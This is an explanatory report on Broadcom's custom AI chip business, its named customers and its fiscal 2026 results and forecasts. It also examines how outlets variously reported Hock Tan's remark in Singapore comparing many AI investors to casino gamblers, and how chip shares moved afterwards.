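# Broadcom's AI chip income and Hock Tan's warning that many AI investors are "in a casino"

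## What Broadcom sells and who buys it

Broadcom is an American semiconductor and software company based in Palo Alto, California. AI chips now bring in more than half of its revenue. It develops custom AI chips, each designed for one customer, for Google, Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI, and sells the networking chips that connect AI processors inside data centres. Its chief executive, Hock Tan, forecasts that AI revenue will double in fiscal 2027 and again in fiscal 2028. On 12 October 2026, Tan told a conference in Singapore that many AI investors have "no clue what they are investing in" and compared them to people in a casino, according to the Fortune article *‘They are in a casino’* (Osmonbekov, 2026). Broadcom guarantees some of the debt that pays for its chips, so it could lose more than future orders if its customers fail.

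### How a custom AI chip gets made

Large AI models run on accelerators, processors that carry out huge numbers of simple calculations at once. Developers use them to build a model from data (training) and then to run the finished model (inference). The best-known accelerators are graphics processing units (GPUs), which Nvidia designs and sells to many buyers.

A company that needs enough accelerators may prefer to commission its own, partly for the price and partly for the design. Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026), in *OpenAI Jalapeño*, an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, point out that OpenAI's new chip is cheaper to use partly because Broadcom's profit margins, though high, are lower than Nvidia's. OpenAI also simplified the chip's memory system and internal network, which saves power. A custom chip need not be limited to its owner's models. Shan and colleagues watched this one run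 open models from other developers in OpenAI's laboratory.

Broadcom's *Form 10-K*, its annual report for fiscal 2025, describes these chips, which the company calls XPUs, as built to each customer's specifications on a Broadcom platform. The platform includes processor cores, circuits that move data on and off the chip at high speed, and packaging that joins several pieces of silicon and their memory into one component. The customer specifies what the chip should do well, and Broadcom turns that into a design a factory can make.

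Jalapeño, OpenAI's chip, shows the division of labour most clearly. In its announcement of 24 June 2026, OpenAI (2026) said it designed the chip using its knowledge of its own models and products. Broadcom converted the design into a physical chip, a step the industry calls silicon implementation, and supplied the networking. The electronics manufacturer Celestica contributed the circuit boards and racks. The main piece of silicon comes from TSMC, the Taiwanese contract manufacturer that also makes Nvidia's competing Rubin chip.

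Tape-out is the point when a finished design goes to the factory. OpenAI counts nine months from initial design to tape-out, while Shan and colleagues count about 16 months from the hiring of the first team members and date the tape-out to November 2025. Volume production comes much later, so a custom chip ties customer and supplier together for years before it earns much for either.

Broadcom also has to order well ahead. Its *Form 10-Q* (2026), the quarterly report for the period to 3 May 2026, lists $128.1 billion of binding purchase commitments, mostly for inventory and nearly all falling in fiscal 2027 and 2028. Broadcom's customers had firmly committed to $164.6 billion of future chip and software purchases, about 30 percent of which the company expected to record as revenue within twelve months. That total includes a long-term contract for custom AI chips signed during the quarter.

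Broadcom records a sale when control of the product passes to the customer. For most of its products, this happens when title transfers in Penang, Malaysia, so Broadcom books the revenue before the chip is used in a data centre. Payment can come later, and customers owed Broadcom $13.7 billion in trade receivables on 2 August 2026, up from $7.1 billion nine months earlier.

Broadcom's chips can sit idle after delivery if memory is short or a building is unfinished. Broadcom does not supply the memory that the systems need. On a 2 September earnings call, which CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* (2026) covers, Tan told analysts that Broadcom asks itself whether customers will put the chips to work on time. A delay does not reverse a sale that Broadcom has already recorded, but it may well postpone the next one.

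### The four named customers

Companies state the size of AI chip orders in gigawatts. The figure is the electrical power needed to run the hardware, and it replaces a count of chips (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Shan and colleagues put Jalapeño's power rating at 700 watts, so one gigawatt (a billion watts) could power at most about 1.4 million of these chips, and fewer in practice because cooling and other equipment use some of that power. Two orders with the same gigawatt figure can differ in value.

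**Google** buys tensor processing units (TPUs), the custom AI chips it develops with Broadcom. The current long-term arrangement dates from April 2026, when the companies were already on the seventh version of the chip. Reuters' *Broadcom signs long-term deal to develop Google's custom AI chips* (2026) describes a single agreement running through 2031, with undisclosed financial terms. Broadcom's *Form 8-K* (2026), a notice to the US securities regulator, describes one agreement to develop and supply future generations of TPUs and a second to supply networking and other components for Google's racks "through up to 2031". The date applies to the components agreement, and "up to" makes it an outer limit.

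During the quarter that ended on 2 August 2026, Broadcom delivered the seventh version, Ironwood, in high volume and began production shipments of its successor, version 8i. Tan gave these details on the September call, according to Constellation Research's *Broadcom reports strong Q3, sees AI chip revenue accelerating in Q4*, and added that Broadcom was shipping ahead of another variant, 8t, from the Taiwanese chip designer MediaTek. Google therefore has a second design partner, though it will remain tied to Broadcom for years.

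**Anthropic**, the developer of the Claude models, uses Google's TPUs in this arrangement rather than a chip of its own, and gets part of that capacity through Broadcom. Anthropic (2026) announced an expansion in April 2026 that built on an increase in its TPU capacity the previous October. It also runs Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips and Nvidia GPUs, and Amazon remains its main cloud provider.

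Broadcom put its part of the April expansion at about 3.5 gigawatts, starting in 2027, but said how much of that capacity Anthropic uses depends on Anthropic's "continued commercial success". By September, Tan was describing a larger plan, with 1 gigawatt of Ironwood chips in 2026, 5 gigawatts of version 8i in 2027 and possibly another 10 gigawatts in 2028. He expects Anthropic to become Broadcom's largest customer for custom chips in 2027, ahead of Google, whose chips Anthropic is using.

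AI labs usually report their sales as annualised revenue, also called run-rate revenue, which is a recent month's or quarter's sales scaled up to a full year. Anthropic reported a run-rate above $30 billion in April 2026, up from about $9 billion at the end of 2025. One month with $2.5 billion in sales is enough to produce a $30 billion run-rate. For a business growing this fast, annualised revenue is much higher than the money received over the past twelve months, and it doesn't subtract costs.

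**OpenAI**, the developer of ChatGPT, announced a collaboration with Broadcom on 13 October 2025. OpenAI would design 10 gigawatts of chips, and Broadcom would install racks of them from the second half of 2026 to the end of 2029. According to OpenAI (2025), the companies had "long-standing agreements" to develop and supply the chips, but had signed only a term sheet for the racks, an outline of the main terms that normally precedes a full contract. Fortune (2025) reported that, according to OpenAI, the deal involved no investment or shares, unlike its agreements with the chipmakers Nvidia and AMD.

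OpenAI built Jalapeño, the collaboration's first product, for inference and planned to start deploying it by the end of 2026. Tan said in September that Broadcom had shipped some in the quarter to 2 August. Shan and colleagues wrote on 25 August that OpenAI would need some time to get beyond engineering samples, and that most of the planned output would arrive at the end of 2027. Both accounts can be right if the first shipments were small. Tan forecasts 1.3 gigawatts for 2027, roughly a quarter of what he expects to deliver to Anthropic. He expects OpenAI to become the second-largest buyer by taking more than 5 gigawatts of Jalapeño and its successor.

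**Meta**, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, uses its own accelerator, the Meta Training and Inference Accelerator (MTIA), mainly to rank and recommend content, and increasingly for generative AI. In April 2026 Meta expanded its partnership with Broadcom, which helps with chip design, packaging and networking (Meta, 2026). The agreement covers several generations of the chip and includes an initial commitment of more than 1 gigawatt. Because of the size of the deal, Tan agreed to leave Meta's board, where he had served for two years, and advise the company on its chip plans.

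MarketBeat's *Broadcom Q2 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026) contains Tan's timetable from June: 3 gigawatts by the end of 2028, with deliveries on the first 1-gigawatt order starting in the second half of 2027. But in September he expected production shipments of an MTIA chip before November 2026. This chip is presumably from an earlier generation, since Meta plans four new generations within two years. Two other custom-chip customers, which Broadcom has not named, had placed orders worth $6 billion by June.

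### Broadcom's accounts in the autumn of 2026

Broadcom's fiscal year ends on the Sunday closest to 31 October and is named after the calendar year in which it ends. Fiscal 2026 ended on 1 November 2026, so fiscal 2027 has already begun, and a chip that Broadcom sells in November 2027 will count towards fiscal 2028. Broadcom's 2 September release (2026) covers the third quarter of fiscal 2026, the three months to 2 August.

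| Third quarter of fiscal 2026 | Amount | Change from a year earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Total revenue | $29.6 billion | +86% |
| AI semiconductor revenue | $16.7 billion | +221% |
| Infrastructure software revenue | $8.8 billion | +29% |
| Operating income under US accounting rules | $16.0 billion | +171% |
| Operating income on Broadcom's adjusted basis | $20.1 billion | +92% |
| Free cash flow | $13.7 billion | +95% |

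Broadcom's AI semiconductor revenue comes from custom AI chips and networking chips for AI data centres, and it made up about 56 percent of total revenue. Custom chips brought in roughly $12 billion, or 73 percent of the AI revenue, and networking chips brought in the rest. Other semiconductors, for products such as broadband equipment and storage systems, brought in about $4 billion. The software business includes VMware, whose products companies use to run their own data centres, and it gives Broadcom a large income that does not depend on AI labs.

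Operating income is revenue minus the costs of running the business, before interest and tax. It was 54 percent of revenue under US accounting rules and 68 percent on the adjusted basis, and both margins are very high for a company that sells hardware. Broadcom's adjusted figure leaves out share-based pay and the gradual write-down of assets from past acquisitions, which together account for almost all of the $4.1 billion difference. Share-based pay is a real cost to shareholders, so the lower margin is the more cautious one to use.

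Custom chips are less profitable per dollar of sales than much of what Broadcom sells. The adjusted gross margin, which deducts only the direct cost of the products, fell from 78 percent to 75 percent over the year. Tan urged analysts on the call to look at the operating margin instead, because revenue is growing much faster than the cost of research and administration. That has been true so far, with adjusted operating expenses up less than 3 percent over the year and revenue up 86 percent.

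Free cash flow is the cash a business generates minus what it spends on buildings and equipment. Broadcom spent $0.5 billion on these in the quarter, little relative to its revenue, because contract manufacturers own much of the plant that makes its chips. It ended the quarter with $24.0 billion in cash and $59.4 billion of debt, down from $65.1 billion at the start of the fiscal year. The debt exceeds the cash by about $35 billion, less than nine months of free cash flow at the latest rate. The debt figure excludes Broadcom's purchase commitments to suppliers.

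Most of the AI income is recent. Osmonbekov added up Broadcom's earnings reports and found about $68 billion of AI semiconductor revenue since late 2023, almost a quarter of it from the third quarter of fiscal 2026. Broadcom forecast another $21.7 billion for the fourth quarter. On the September call, Tan also raised a forecast for fiscal 2026 from $56 billion to $58 billion. This forecast must be for AI semiconductors, although CRN presents it as total revenue, because Broadcom had already taken in $71.1 billion in the first three quarters. Tan expects the business to double twice from the $58 billion.

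## What Tan said in Singapore, and how the reports differ

Tan made his remarks at the DBS Asia Future Forward Conference, which the Singaporean bank DBS held for the first time on 12 October 2026. DBS (2026) expected about 700 business leaders, entrepreneurs and investors to attend. *首屆星展亞洲峰會明登場聚焦AI TikTok周受資、Intel陳立武等重量級領袖對談*, a preview on the Taiwanese financial site 鉅亨網, describes them as the bank's corporate and wealth-management clients, so many of the listeners were presumably investors.

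Hock Tan shared the stage with Lip-Bu Tan, chief executive of the American chipmaker Intel, and Tan Su Shan, chief executive of DBS, who moderated. *‘Wasting money, spending tokens’* (Tan and Tan, 2026), an article in Singapore's *Business Times*, reports that they discussed where the next trillion dollars of AI investment would come from.

Each outlet quoted different fragments of the session. Together, the reports contain five separate claims, which headlines often merged into one warning about AI.

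### The five claims

Tan thinks many AI investors do not understand what they are buying and expect too much of it. He told the conference that they "set very extreme expectations" and then find that "it's almost like they are in a casino". Osmonbekov took the wording from Bloomberg's report. The remarks as reported concern what investors know and hope for, and include no forecast that AI chip sales will fall.

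Four months earlier, in June, Broadcom forecast $16 billion of AI semiconductor revenue for the quarter to 2 August. Some analysts had hoped for more than $17 billion, and the shares at one point fell more than 10 percent in after-hours trading, according to 董 in *亮眼财报后股价大跌？*. In an interview on 5 June, Tan called the AI environment surreal and said that watching the share price brought only worry. Broadcom later recorded $16.7 billion for the quarter, above its own forecast but below what those analysts had hoped for.

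Press reports had put OpenAI's annualised revenue at $50 billion at the end of September. Tan said the company is "still losing money because they're spending a lot on training", so the figure "doesn't tell anything at this point" beyond the potential for more revenue. Osmonbekov adds that Tan accepted the figure as a sign of a viable business model. 李, in *博通CEO：许多AI投资者如同赌场赌徒，AI发展最大制约因素是资本*, an article on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, writes nearly the opposite, that rising revenue does not yet prove the model works. 李's version is closer to the words Bloomberg quoted, which go no further than "a lot of potential revenue growth".

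In KSL's *Broadcom CEO says biggest hurdle in AI-fuelled tech growth is capital*, a short early report from Reuters, Tan was more positive about the labs' sales. He credits both Anthropic and OpenAI with showing that they can earn significant revenue from their latest models, which people use as personal assistants. The accounts are consistent if Tan thinks the labs' revenue is real but is unsure whether they will eventually make a profit.

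Tan also criticized the companies that buy AI services. "Most companies out there cannot find any return on investment," he said, and people were "just wasting money, spending tokens" to understand the technology. Tokens are small pieces of text that AI companies use to measure and charge for the use of their models. Tan compared these businesses to a child who gets $10 from their parents at an arcade and spends it in ten minutes without learning anything.

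The reports quote Tan's arcade story differently. In the *Business Times*, the parents give the child "$10". In *Intel, Broadcom CEOs flag AI industry challenges at financial event* (Deutscher, 2026), they give "$10 of tokens", which makes the comparison work better because arcades and AI companies both sell tokens. Unless Tan told the story twice, at least one of these quotations is not word for word. That is a reason to be careful with every short phrase quoted from the session, including the one about the casino.

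The reports also differ on whose problem the waste is. Tan and Tan describe companies whose uses of AI are still "subtle" and do not necessarily raise productivity. In Deutscher's account, Hock Tan was also talking about the AI labs. He said a sizeable part of their revenue from businesses comes from pilot projects, and that they should find more customers who get a return on their spending. Deutscher's version bears more directly on Broadcom, because when a business ends a trial, a lab that has to pay for chips loses revenue.

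On funding, Tan said that a lack of capital "might be the biggest constraint" on the AI industry. Reuters reported more firmly that capital is the constraint Broadcom itself will face. *英特尔和博通CEO同日警告：资本已成AI最大瓶颈* (龙) reports, in Chinese translation, that Tan said he thinks capital is the biggest constraint. It matters somewhat whether he meant the industry or his own company, because Broadcom loses orders if its customers cannot raise money, but has to stop helping them pay if it cannot raise money itself.

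Hock Tan contrasted capital with the physical shortages of the previous two years, in memory, electricity and wafers, the silicon discs that factories cut into chips. 龙 writes as though the industry had already overcome them. In the other Wallstreetcn article, Hock Tan expects the wafer shortage to ease only in 2028 or 2029, which fits better with everything else he said about supply. Lip-Bu Tan agreed that the main challenge ahead was "capital and the cost of capital", and added that people would eventually want a return. Tan Su Shan said that markets were reassessing the risks of financing AI after so much spending.

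Tan also said that demand for computing exceeded supply and would continue to do so until 2029 or even 2030. Deutscher distinguishes two dates that other reports do not. Tan expected the shortage of some data-centre chips to ease by 2028 or 2029, but said the industry might be unable to provide all the computing capacity customers want until some time in 2030. The capacity shortage could outlast the chip shortage because delivered chips can sit idle. Lip-Bu Tan expected a shorter hardware shortage, lasting another two to three years.

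Tan qualified this demand forecast, warning that demand could slow markedly if customers adopted advanced models more slowly than expected or if the models stopped improving, according to the Wallstreetcn summary. The *Business Times* reported him as saying that the boom had so far centred on hardware suppliers, the sellers of "picks and shovels", a phrase from the gold rushes, when merchants could profit from miners who found nothing. "If there're only picks and shovels, this phenomenon will not sustain," he said. In his view, whether the boom lasts depends on whether companies can build frontier models, the most capable kind, that create a lot of value. Broadcom is one of the largest of these hardware suppliers, so Tan was saying that its own sales ultimately depend on its customers' success.

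박 (2026), in *브로드컴 CEO "AI 성장 걸림돌은 반도체 아닌 자본"*, an article for the South Korean site iNews24, explains how Tan's statements about demand and capital are connected. Factories could make enough chips and the industry could still slow down, because buyers also have to pay for buildings and power equipment and may not be able to raise the money. Customers may therefore want more than they can buy, so even a company with more orders than it can fill could have reason to worry about capital.

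### The fall in chip shares

Chip shares fell in New York on the day of the panel and in Seoul the day after.

| Share, fund or index | When | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | 12 October | −1.9% |
| Intel | 12 October | −3.2% |
| Philadelphia Semiconductor Index | 12 October | −2.7% |
| iShares Semiconductor fund | 12 October | −3% |
| SK Hynix | 13 October, during trading | about −7% |
| Samsung Electronics | 13 October, during trading | about −5% |

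The Philadelphia index and the iShares fund follow chip companies listed in the United States. SK Hynix and Samsung are South Korean memory chip makers. Their figures are from the middle of a trading day, so the closing prices may have differed. Before the New York market opened on 13 October, Broadcom had fallen another 1 percent and the iShares fund another 2 percent, according to MarketWatch's *Was Broadcom CEO bullish or bearish on AI?* (2026).

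People in the market cited Hock Tan's comments as a reason for the falls on both days. The timing makes this possible, since Reuters' report was on KSL's website more than six hours before the New York exchanges opened on 12 October. But the report led with capital and didn't mention a casino. Traders who reacted to the panel that morning could have been reacting to Hock Tan's view of funding, his view of investors, or something Lip-Bu Tan said.

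The pattern of the falls is not clear evidence that the casino remark caused them either. Broadcom lost less than the index and much less than Intel. If investors had concluded that Tan knew something bad about his own customers, Broadcom's shares would probably have done worse than others, though a remark about AI investors in general could have hurt the whole sector. The drop was also small for Broadcom. In June, a forecast about 6 percent below what some analysts wanted had moved the shares at least five times as far.

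The larger falls in Seoul have a more direct explanation. Lip-Bu Tan said on the panel that growth in memory chips might slow before growth in other kinds, and SK Hynix and Samsung both depend on selling memory for AI servers. Shares had also fallen in New York before Korean investors traded, and some of the selling in Seoul may have been a reaction to that.

Investors were already nervous before the Singapore panel. The week before, OpenAI's annualised sales figure had moved markets. The Australian data-centre company Firmus withdrew its planned share offering on 9 October because investors did not want to pay the price. Days before the panel, the American investor Ray Dalio had warned of a "classic bubble" at another conference in Singapore, according to CNA's *‘Phenomenal’ amount of capital going into AI could be more spread out* (2026). 박 attributes the fall in US chip shares to both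 worry about AI investment and profit-taking, the sale of shares that have already risen. Daily share prices are not enough to link the fall to a single remark, which would require comparing minute-by-minute prices with the time each comment reached traders.

### Two readings of "casino"

Most outlets followed Bloomberg, which reported that Tan had likened many AI investors to casino gamblers because they did not know what they were investing in. The Chinese-language *Hong Kong Economic Journal*, whose account MarketWatch summarised, reported instead that the gamblers were people who sell shares because of short-term data, such as the OpenAI sales figure.

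| | Bloomberg | *Hong Kong Economic Journal* |
|---|---|---|
| Who is gambling | Investors who do not know what they own | Investors who sell on short-term data |
| Their mistake | They expect too much | They read too much into one figure |
| What a shareholder might conclude | AI shares may cost too much | The latest selling may be a mistake |
| Form in which the remark survives | Direct quotations | A paraphrase |

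The dispute over one comparison mattered to traders because a shareholder who accepted Bloomberg's version might sell, while one who accepted the *Journal*'s might hold or buy more.

Tan's quoted words fit Bloomberg's reading better. "No clue what they are investing in" describes someone who does not understand a company or an industry, and would be an odd criticism of someone who sells too fast. "Extreme expectations" also suits a hopeful buyer more than a nervous seller. Another Hong Kong article, 李 (2026), *AI晶片需求續強 博通英特爾高層齊稱未見泡沫*, gives the same reason as Bloomberg, that investors know too little about the industry. It appeared on the evening of the conference, before US trading began. Its headline says that neither chief executive saw a bubble, so the article is unlikely to have been written to make Tan sound gloomy.

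Still, the articles that agree with Bloomberg count as only one source, because Osmonbekov, Deutscher and the reports on Wallstreetcn and iNews24 all drew on its account. Bloomberg's quotation also reached other outlets as two fragments with a gap between them. The first is about having no clue, and the second is about extreme expectations and the casino. The second begins with the verb "set", for which Osmonbekov supplies the subject "they" and Deutscher supplies "many investors". If Tan mentioned in the gap people who sold because of OpenAI's figure, the casino remark could have been about them.

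Other parts of the session make the *Journal*'s version plausible. Tan had said that nobody can learn much from OpenAI's revenue figure at this point, and anyone who believes that would also think it foolish to buy or sell on the basis of it. Deutscher presents the casino line as a comment on the sharp swings in AI shares, which puts it somewhere between the two readings. In June, when Broadcom's shares fell after a strong quarter, Tan complained that investors punish a company for missing very high hopes.

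MarketWatch relayed the *Journal*'s account without quoting a full sentence, and Tan's words had probably been translated from English into Chinese and back. MarketWatch asked Broadcom and DBS for a recording or transcript and was still trying to get one when it published on 13 October. Only a full record of the session could show what Tan said between the reported fragments.

The published evidence favors Bloomberg's reading, but only moderately. The two readings also overlap, because an investor who expects too much of a company is often the one who sells in a hurry when a single number disappoints. Tan may well have been making a broad complaint about people who do not understand AI companies, prompted by the previous week's trading. He does not predict in either version that demand for AI chips will fall.

 

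Rich Privorotsky, who heads a European trading desk at Goldman Sachs, said Tan's comments had been "taken wildly out of context", MarketWatch reports, because both Broadcom and Intel had reaffirmed exceptionally strong demand for another two to three years, and potentially through 2030. He accurately describes what the two chief executives said about demand, but that does not settle what Tan meant by a casino. A supplier can have more orders than it can fill and still think that the people buying AI shares are ignorant. The context also included Tan's doubts about OpenAI's profits, wasted spending and the supply of capital, which Privorotsky does not mention in the quoted remarks.

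Wolf Richter, who writes the financial blog Wolf Street, thought the gambling comparison contained an essential truth. He said it remains uncertain what the AI labs' business model will be, how other businesses will profit from AI, and what return the infrastructure will earn. He added that financing all of it is the biggest constraint. Tan had raised nearly all of these points on the panel, so Richter's argument holds even if the *Journal* reported the casino remark correctly.

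Privorotsky and Richter therefore disagree mainly about which facts should matter to an investor. Privorotsky focuses on orders over the next few years, and Richter on whether the companies placing them will ever earn enough to justify them. MarketWatch expected firmer evidence later that week from the results of two suppliers, TSMC and the chipmaking-equipment manufacturer ASML. Those results could show how strong orders were, which is Privorotsky's point, but they could reveal little about AI labs' profits.

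Elon Musk, the chief executive of Tesla and SpaceX, replied on X to a post about Tan's comments: "No crying in the casino." The Taiwanese outlet 三立新聞網 took this to mean that people who make risky AI investments must accept the chance of losing money (*不懂AI就投資！博通CEO批像賭徒 馬斯克酸「這句」*). The joke assumes the casino comparison is fair, and it could apply equally to a buyer who paid too much or a seller who panicked.

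## The case that the warning and the forecasts are consistent

Tan expects Broadcom's AI revenue to quadruple between fiscal 2026 and fiscal 2028, yet he thinks many people who buy AI shares have no idea what they own. There is a good case that a chip supplier and an investor are betting on different things, which would make the two views consistent.

Broadcom gets paid soon after it delivers the chips, whether or not they ever earn the buyer a profit. Someone who owns shares in an AI lab makes money only if the lab becomes profitable or another investor pays more for the shares. Demand for chips can also exceed what Broadcom can supply while investors overpay for AI companies, since strong demand for a product doesn't justify every share price. Broadcom's forecast ends in October 2028, and it may take much longer to find out whether OpenAI can make a lasting profit. If this is right, Broadcom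 could meet every forecast while investors in its customers lose most of their money.

### When Broadcom gets paid

Broadcom's accounts show that its customers pay quickly. The $13.7 billion they owed on 2 August equals about 42 days of sales at that quarter's rate, compared with about 36 days at the end of fiscal 2025, so payment has slowed a little. Both figures include software customers, and chip buyers alone could pay faster or slower. Broadcom usually gets paid within a couple of months, long before anyone can tell whether a chip has earned back its cost.

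Even an ordinary supplier takes some risk, because it has to order parts before its customers pay. Tan told analysts in September that Broadcom had "secured the supply" for its fiscal 2027 and 2028 forecasts. He meant this as reassurance, but securing supply usually means promising to buy it, and Broadcom's binding purchase commitments had already reached $128.1 billion in May. If a customer cut its plans, Broadcom could be left paying for parts of a chip that was designed for that customer and would be hard to sell to anyone else.

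Broadcom's risk is much closer to an investor's when it helps finance the buyer. In June 2026 it set up the AI XPV platform with the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone to finance more than 20 gigawatts of computing capacity for OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2028. Outside investors put up the money, and Broadcom guarantees part of the debt where it thinks this is necessary.

Suppose Broadcom sells $10 billion of chips to a special-purpose vehicle, a separate company that borrows money to buy the chips and leases them to a lab. Broadcom guarantees $4 billion of the vehicle's debt. Two years later the lab stops paying, and the chips sell for too little to repay the lenders. Broadcom has already recorded the $10 billion as revenue, but it may now have to pay the lenders as much as $4 billion. If so, it would lose money for the same reason as the lab's shareholders, because the lab did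 not earn enough from the chips.

Amie Thuener, Broadcom's chief financial officer, told analysts in September that the company considers these guarantees low-risk. One reason she gave was the labs' "strong profitability trajectory", according to StatementDog's *博通 (AVGO) 2026 Q3 法說會逐字稿*, a transcript of the call on a Taiwanese investment site. Less than six weeks later, Tan said in Singapore that OpenAI was still losing money and that its sales figure showed only the potential for more revenue. That uncertainty matters more to a guarantor than to a supplier that has already been paid in full, and Tan's doubt about OpenAI's profits is hard to reconcile with Thuener's confidence.

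The argument that suppliers and investors face different risks applies well to Google and Meta, which pay for their own chips. Tan said that four of Broadcom's six custom-chip customers are financially secure enough to do so. The argument applies less well to OpenAI and Anthropic, which account for most of the capacity that customers plan to install.

### How firm the forecasts are

Broadcom expects AI semiconductor revenue of $58 billion in fiscal 2026, about $115 billion in fiscal 2027 and $230 billion in fiscal 2028. That revenue was $20 billion in fiscal 2025, according to Channel Dive, so Tan is forecasting that it will grow more than elevenfold in three years.

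He also told analysts that Broadcom would ship about $350 billion of AI semiconductors over the next two fiscal years, rounding up the sum of his $115 billion and $230 billion forecasts. StatementDog's transcript has "we won't ship $350 billion", while CRN has "will ship". CRN's version must be right, because Tan had just added up his own forecasts and was expressing "a pretty high degree of confidence" in the total.

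The fiscal 2027 forecast of $115 billion is much easier to reach than the fiscal 2028 forecast of $230 billion. Broadcom expected $21.7 billion in AI revenue in the fourth quarter of fiscal 2026. Four quarters at that level would bring in about $87 billion, and steady growth of about 12 percent a quarter would raise the total to $115 billion. Reaching $230 billion the following year would then require growth of about 23 percent a quarter. Broadcom's AI revenue grew by 54 percent in one quarter in the summer of 2026, but from a far smaller base.

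Some figures for future sales are much firmer than others. An order is a contract to buy a particular product, and a customer that cancels may have to pay for it. Backlog is the total value of undelivered orders. In December 2025 Broadcom put its AI backlog at $73 billion and expected to ship it over the next 18 months, according to Converge Digest's *Broadcom posts record Q4 as AI growth accelerates*. Two orders from Anthropic, for $10 billion and $11 billion, made up more than a quarter of that backlog if Broadcom had not yet delivered any part of them. VectorShift, which lists both orders, gives a total backlog of $162 billion, including software, up from $110 billion a quarter earlier.

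Accounting rules require a stricter count of what customers have contracted to buy. That count was $164.6 billion in May 2026, less than half of the $345 billion that Tan forecasts for AI chips alone in fiscal 2027 and 2028. But it must leave out many short-term orders, because Broadcom expected to record only about $49 billion of it as revenue within twelve months, and then took in $29.6 billion in the next three months. The firm orders behind the forecast are therefore larger than the official count implies, though nobody outside Broadcom can say by how much.

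Guidance is a company's estimate of its results for a coming period, usually the next quarter. When Broadcom issues guidance, it already has most of the orders for that quarter, and many of the chips are in production. It still describes its guidance as "only an estimate" and warns that actual results could differ materially.

The figures for fiscal 2027 and 2028 are a long-range outlook, which is less firm than quarterly guidance. Tan said Broadcom had "line of sight" to $230 billion, meaning he can see where the sales would come from, but he did not say that customers had signed contracts for all of them. Thuener added that Broadcom gave the figures to show the direction of growth and does not intend to update them every quarter. If the fiscal 2028 figure began to look too high, investors might not hear about it for some time.

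### Tan's record so far

Tan's recent forecasts have mostly been too low.

| Date of forecast | What Broadcom expected | What has happened |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | AI revenue to grow faster in fiscal 2026 than the 50–60% expected for fiscal 2025 | On course for 186% |
| December 2025 | $8.2 billion in the first quarter of fiscal 2026 | $8.4 billion |
| December 2025 | $73 billion of AI backlog to ship within 18 months | On course for $58 billion in fiscal 2026 alone |
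| March 2026 | More than $100 billion from AI chips in 2027 | Forecast raised to about $115 billion |
| June 2026 | $16.0 billion in the third quarter | $16.7 billion |
| June 2026 | $56 billion in fiscal 2026 | Forecast raised to $58 billion |
| September 2026 | $21.7 billion in the fourth quarter | Results due on 9 December |

The first forecast in the table comes from the September 2025 earnings call, which StatementDog's *博通 (AVGO) 2025 Q3 法說會逐字稿* summarises. Tan did not give a number then, but Broadcom later reported growth of 65 percent for fiscal 2025, and the same rate would have produced about $33 billion in fiscal 2026. The forecast is now $58 billion.

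The December backlog was also a low estimate of future sales. If Broadcom met its fourth-quarter guidance and then stopped growing, it would sell about $101 billion of AI semiconductors in the six quarters from November 2025 to the spring of 2027. That is nearly 40 percent more than the backlog, because customers kept placing new orders.

On the earnings call in March 2026, Tan said Broadcom could foresee more than $100 billion of revenue from AI chips in 2027. That figure was a minimum, so the September forecast of about $115 billion may mean he had become only a little more optimistic. He also raised the fiscal 2026 forecast by a modest $2 billion, about $0.7 billion of which came from third-quarter sales that had already beaten guidance.

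Broadcom has not yet published its results for fiscal 2026. On 30 November, EconoTimes' *Nvidia Revenue Climbs 103% to $115.8 Billion; Broadcom AI Revenue Jumps 221%* (2026) still gave 9 December as the release date. The $58 billion therefore remains a forecast, although Broadcom had earned about $36 billion of it by the beginning of August.

This is a good record, but it covers a single year in which demand for AI chips rose faster than almost anyone expected. A cautious supplier will beat its forecasts in a year like that, so the results are little evidence of how well Tan would foresee a slowdown. None of his forecasts for 2027 or 2028 can be checked yet. The quarterly forecasts were also easier to get right, because Broadcom already had the orders and only had to deliver them.

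Shareholders' reactions support part of what Tan said in Singapore. Broadcom's shares fell about 11 percent after its record results in December 2025, though AI shares were volatile at the time. Broadcom's shares fell again in June, according to Value The Markets, after another quarter of record AI revenue. Investors who sell after results like these must have hoped for even more. Tan was already complaining about extreme expectations in September, almost six weeks before he mentioned a casino. When an analyst asked what could push the 2027 figure higher, he replied, "Whatever I tell you, you guys go on and bring a bigger number."

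### What limits shipments

Tan says demand for Broadcom's chips in fiscal 2027 exceeds $115 billion, and that supply and construction limit the figure. The most advanced wafers are scarce, and so are substrates, the layered boards that connect a chip to the rest of the system. Broadcom is opening its own substrate plant in Singapore in fiscal 2027 to ease that shortage. It planned to spend $1.4 billion on plants and equipment in the fourth quarter, nearly three times as much as in the third.

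Shortages of two kinds of memory can also delay a delivery. High-bandwidth memory sits beside the processor in the same package, so Broadcom cannot finish a chip without it. AI servers also need ordinary system memory, which customers usually have to obtain themselves.

The slowest part is the data centre. It needs what the industry calls "land, power and shell", meaning a site, an electricity supply and a finished building. These take so long to arrange that, according to Tan, they determine when new capacity can open. Broadcom reviews each customer's sites before it believes that an order will go ahead on time.

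Tan calls the outlook "carefully structured" because Broadcom starts with what its customers ask for and removes whatever they will have nowhere to install. It then compares the rest with the wafers, substrates and high-bandwidth memory it expects to get. This makes the outlook more trustworthy than a total of customers' requests.

Tan was less clear about which of these limits matters most for fiscal 2027. He said Broadcom would raise the forecast if it could obtain more parts, which implies that the limit is supply. In the same answer he said Broadcom could ship "significantly more" but wondered whether customers would put the chips to work on time, which implies that the limit is unfinished data centres. If supply is the limit, other customers would take the chips of any that dropped out, but if the data centres are late, there may be no one else ready to take them.

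There is also some doubt about whose chips will go into the buildings. Vivek Arya, an analyst at Bank of America, said on the September call that AI labs often rely on cloud companies for sites and electricity, and that those companies may prefer other chips. Tan agreed that the labs depend on others for now. He expects them to run their own data centres eventually, but much of the capacity for 2027 must go into buildings that already exist or are under construction.

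### How much demand could fall

If customers want far more than Broadcom can deliver, their plans could shrink considerably without affecting its sales. This is probably the best reason to think that Tan can be both worried about the AI industry and confident about his forecast. Estimating how far those plans could shrink before sales suffered requires knowing how much Broadcom earns from each gigawatt, and Tan gave two very different answers in September.

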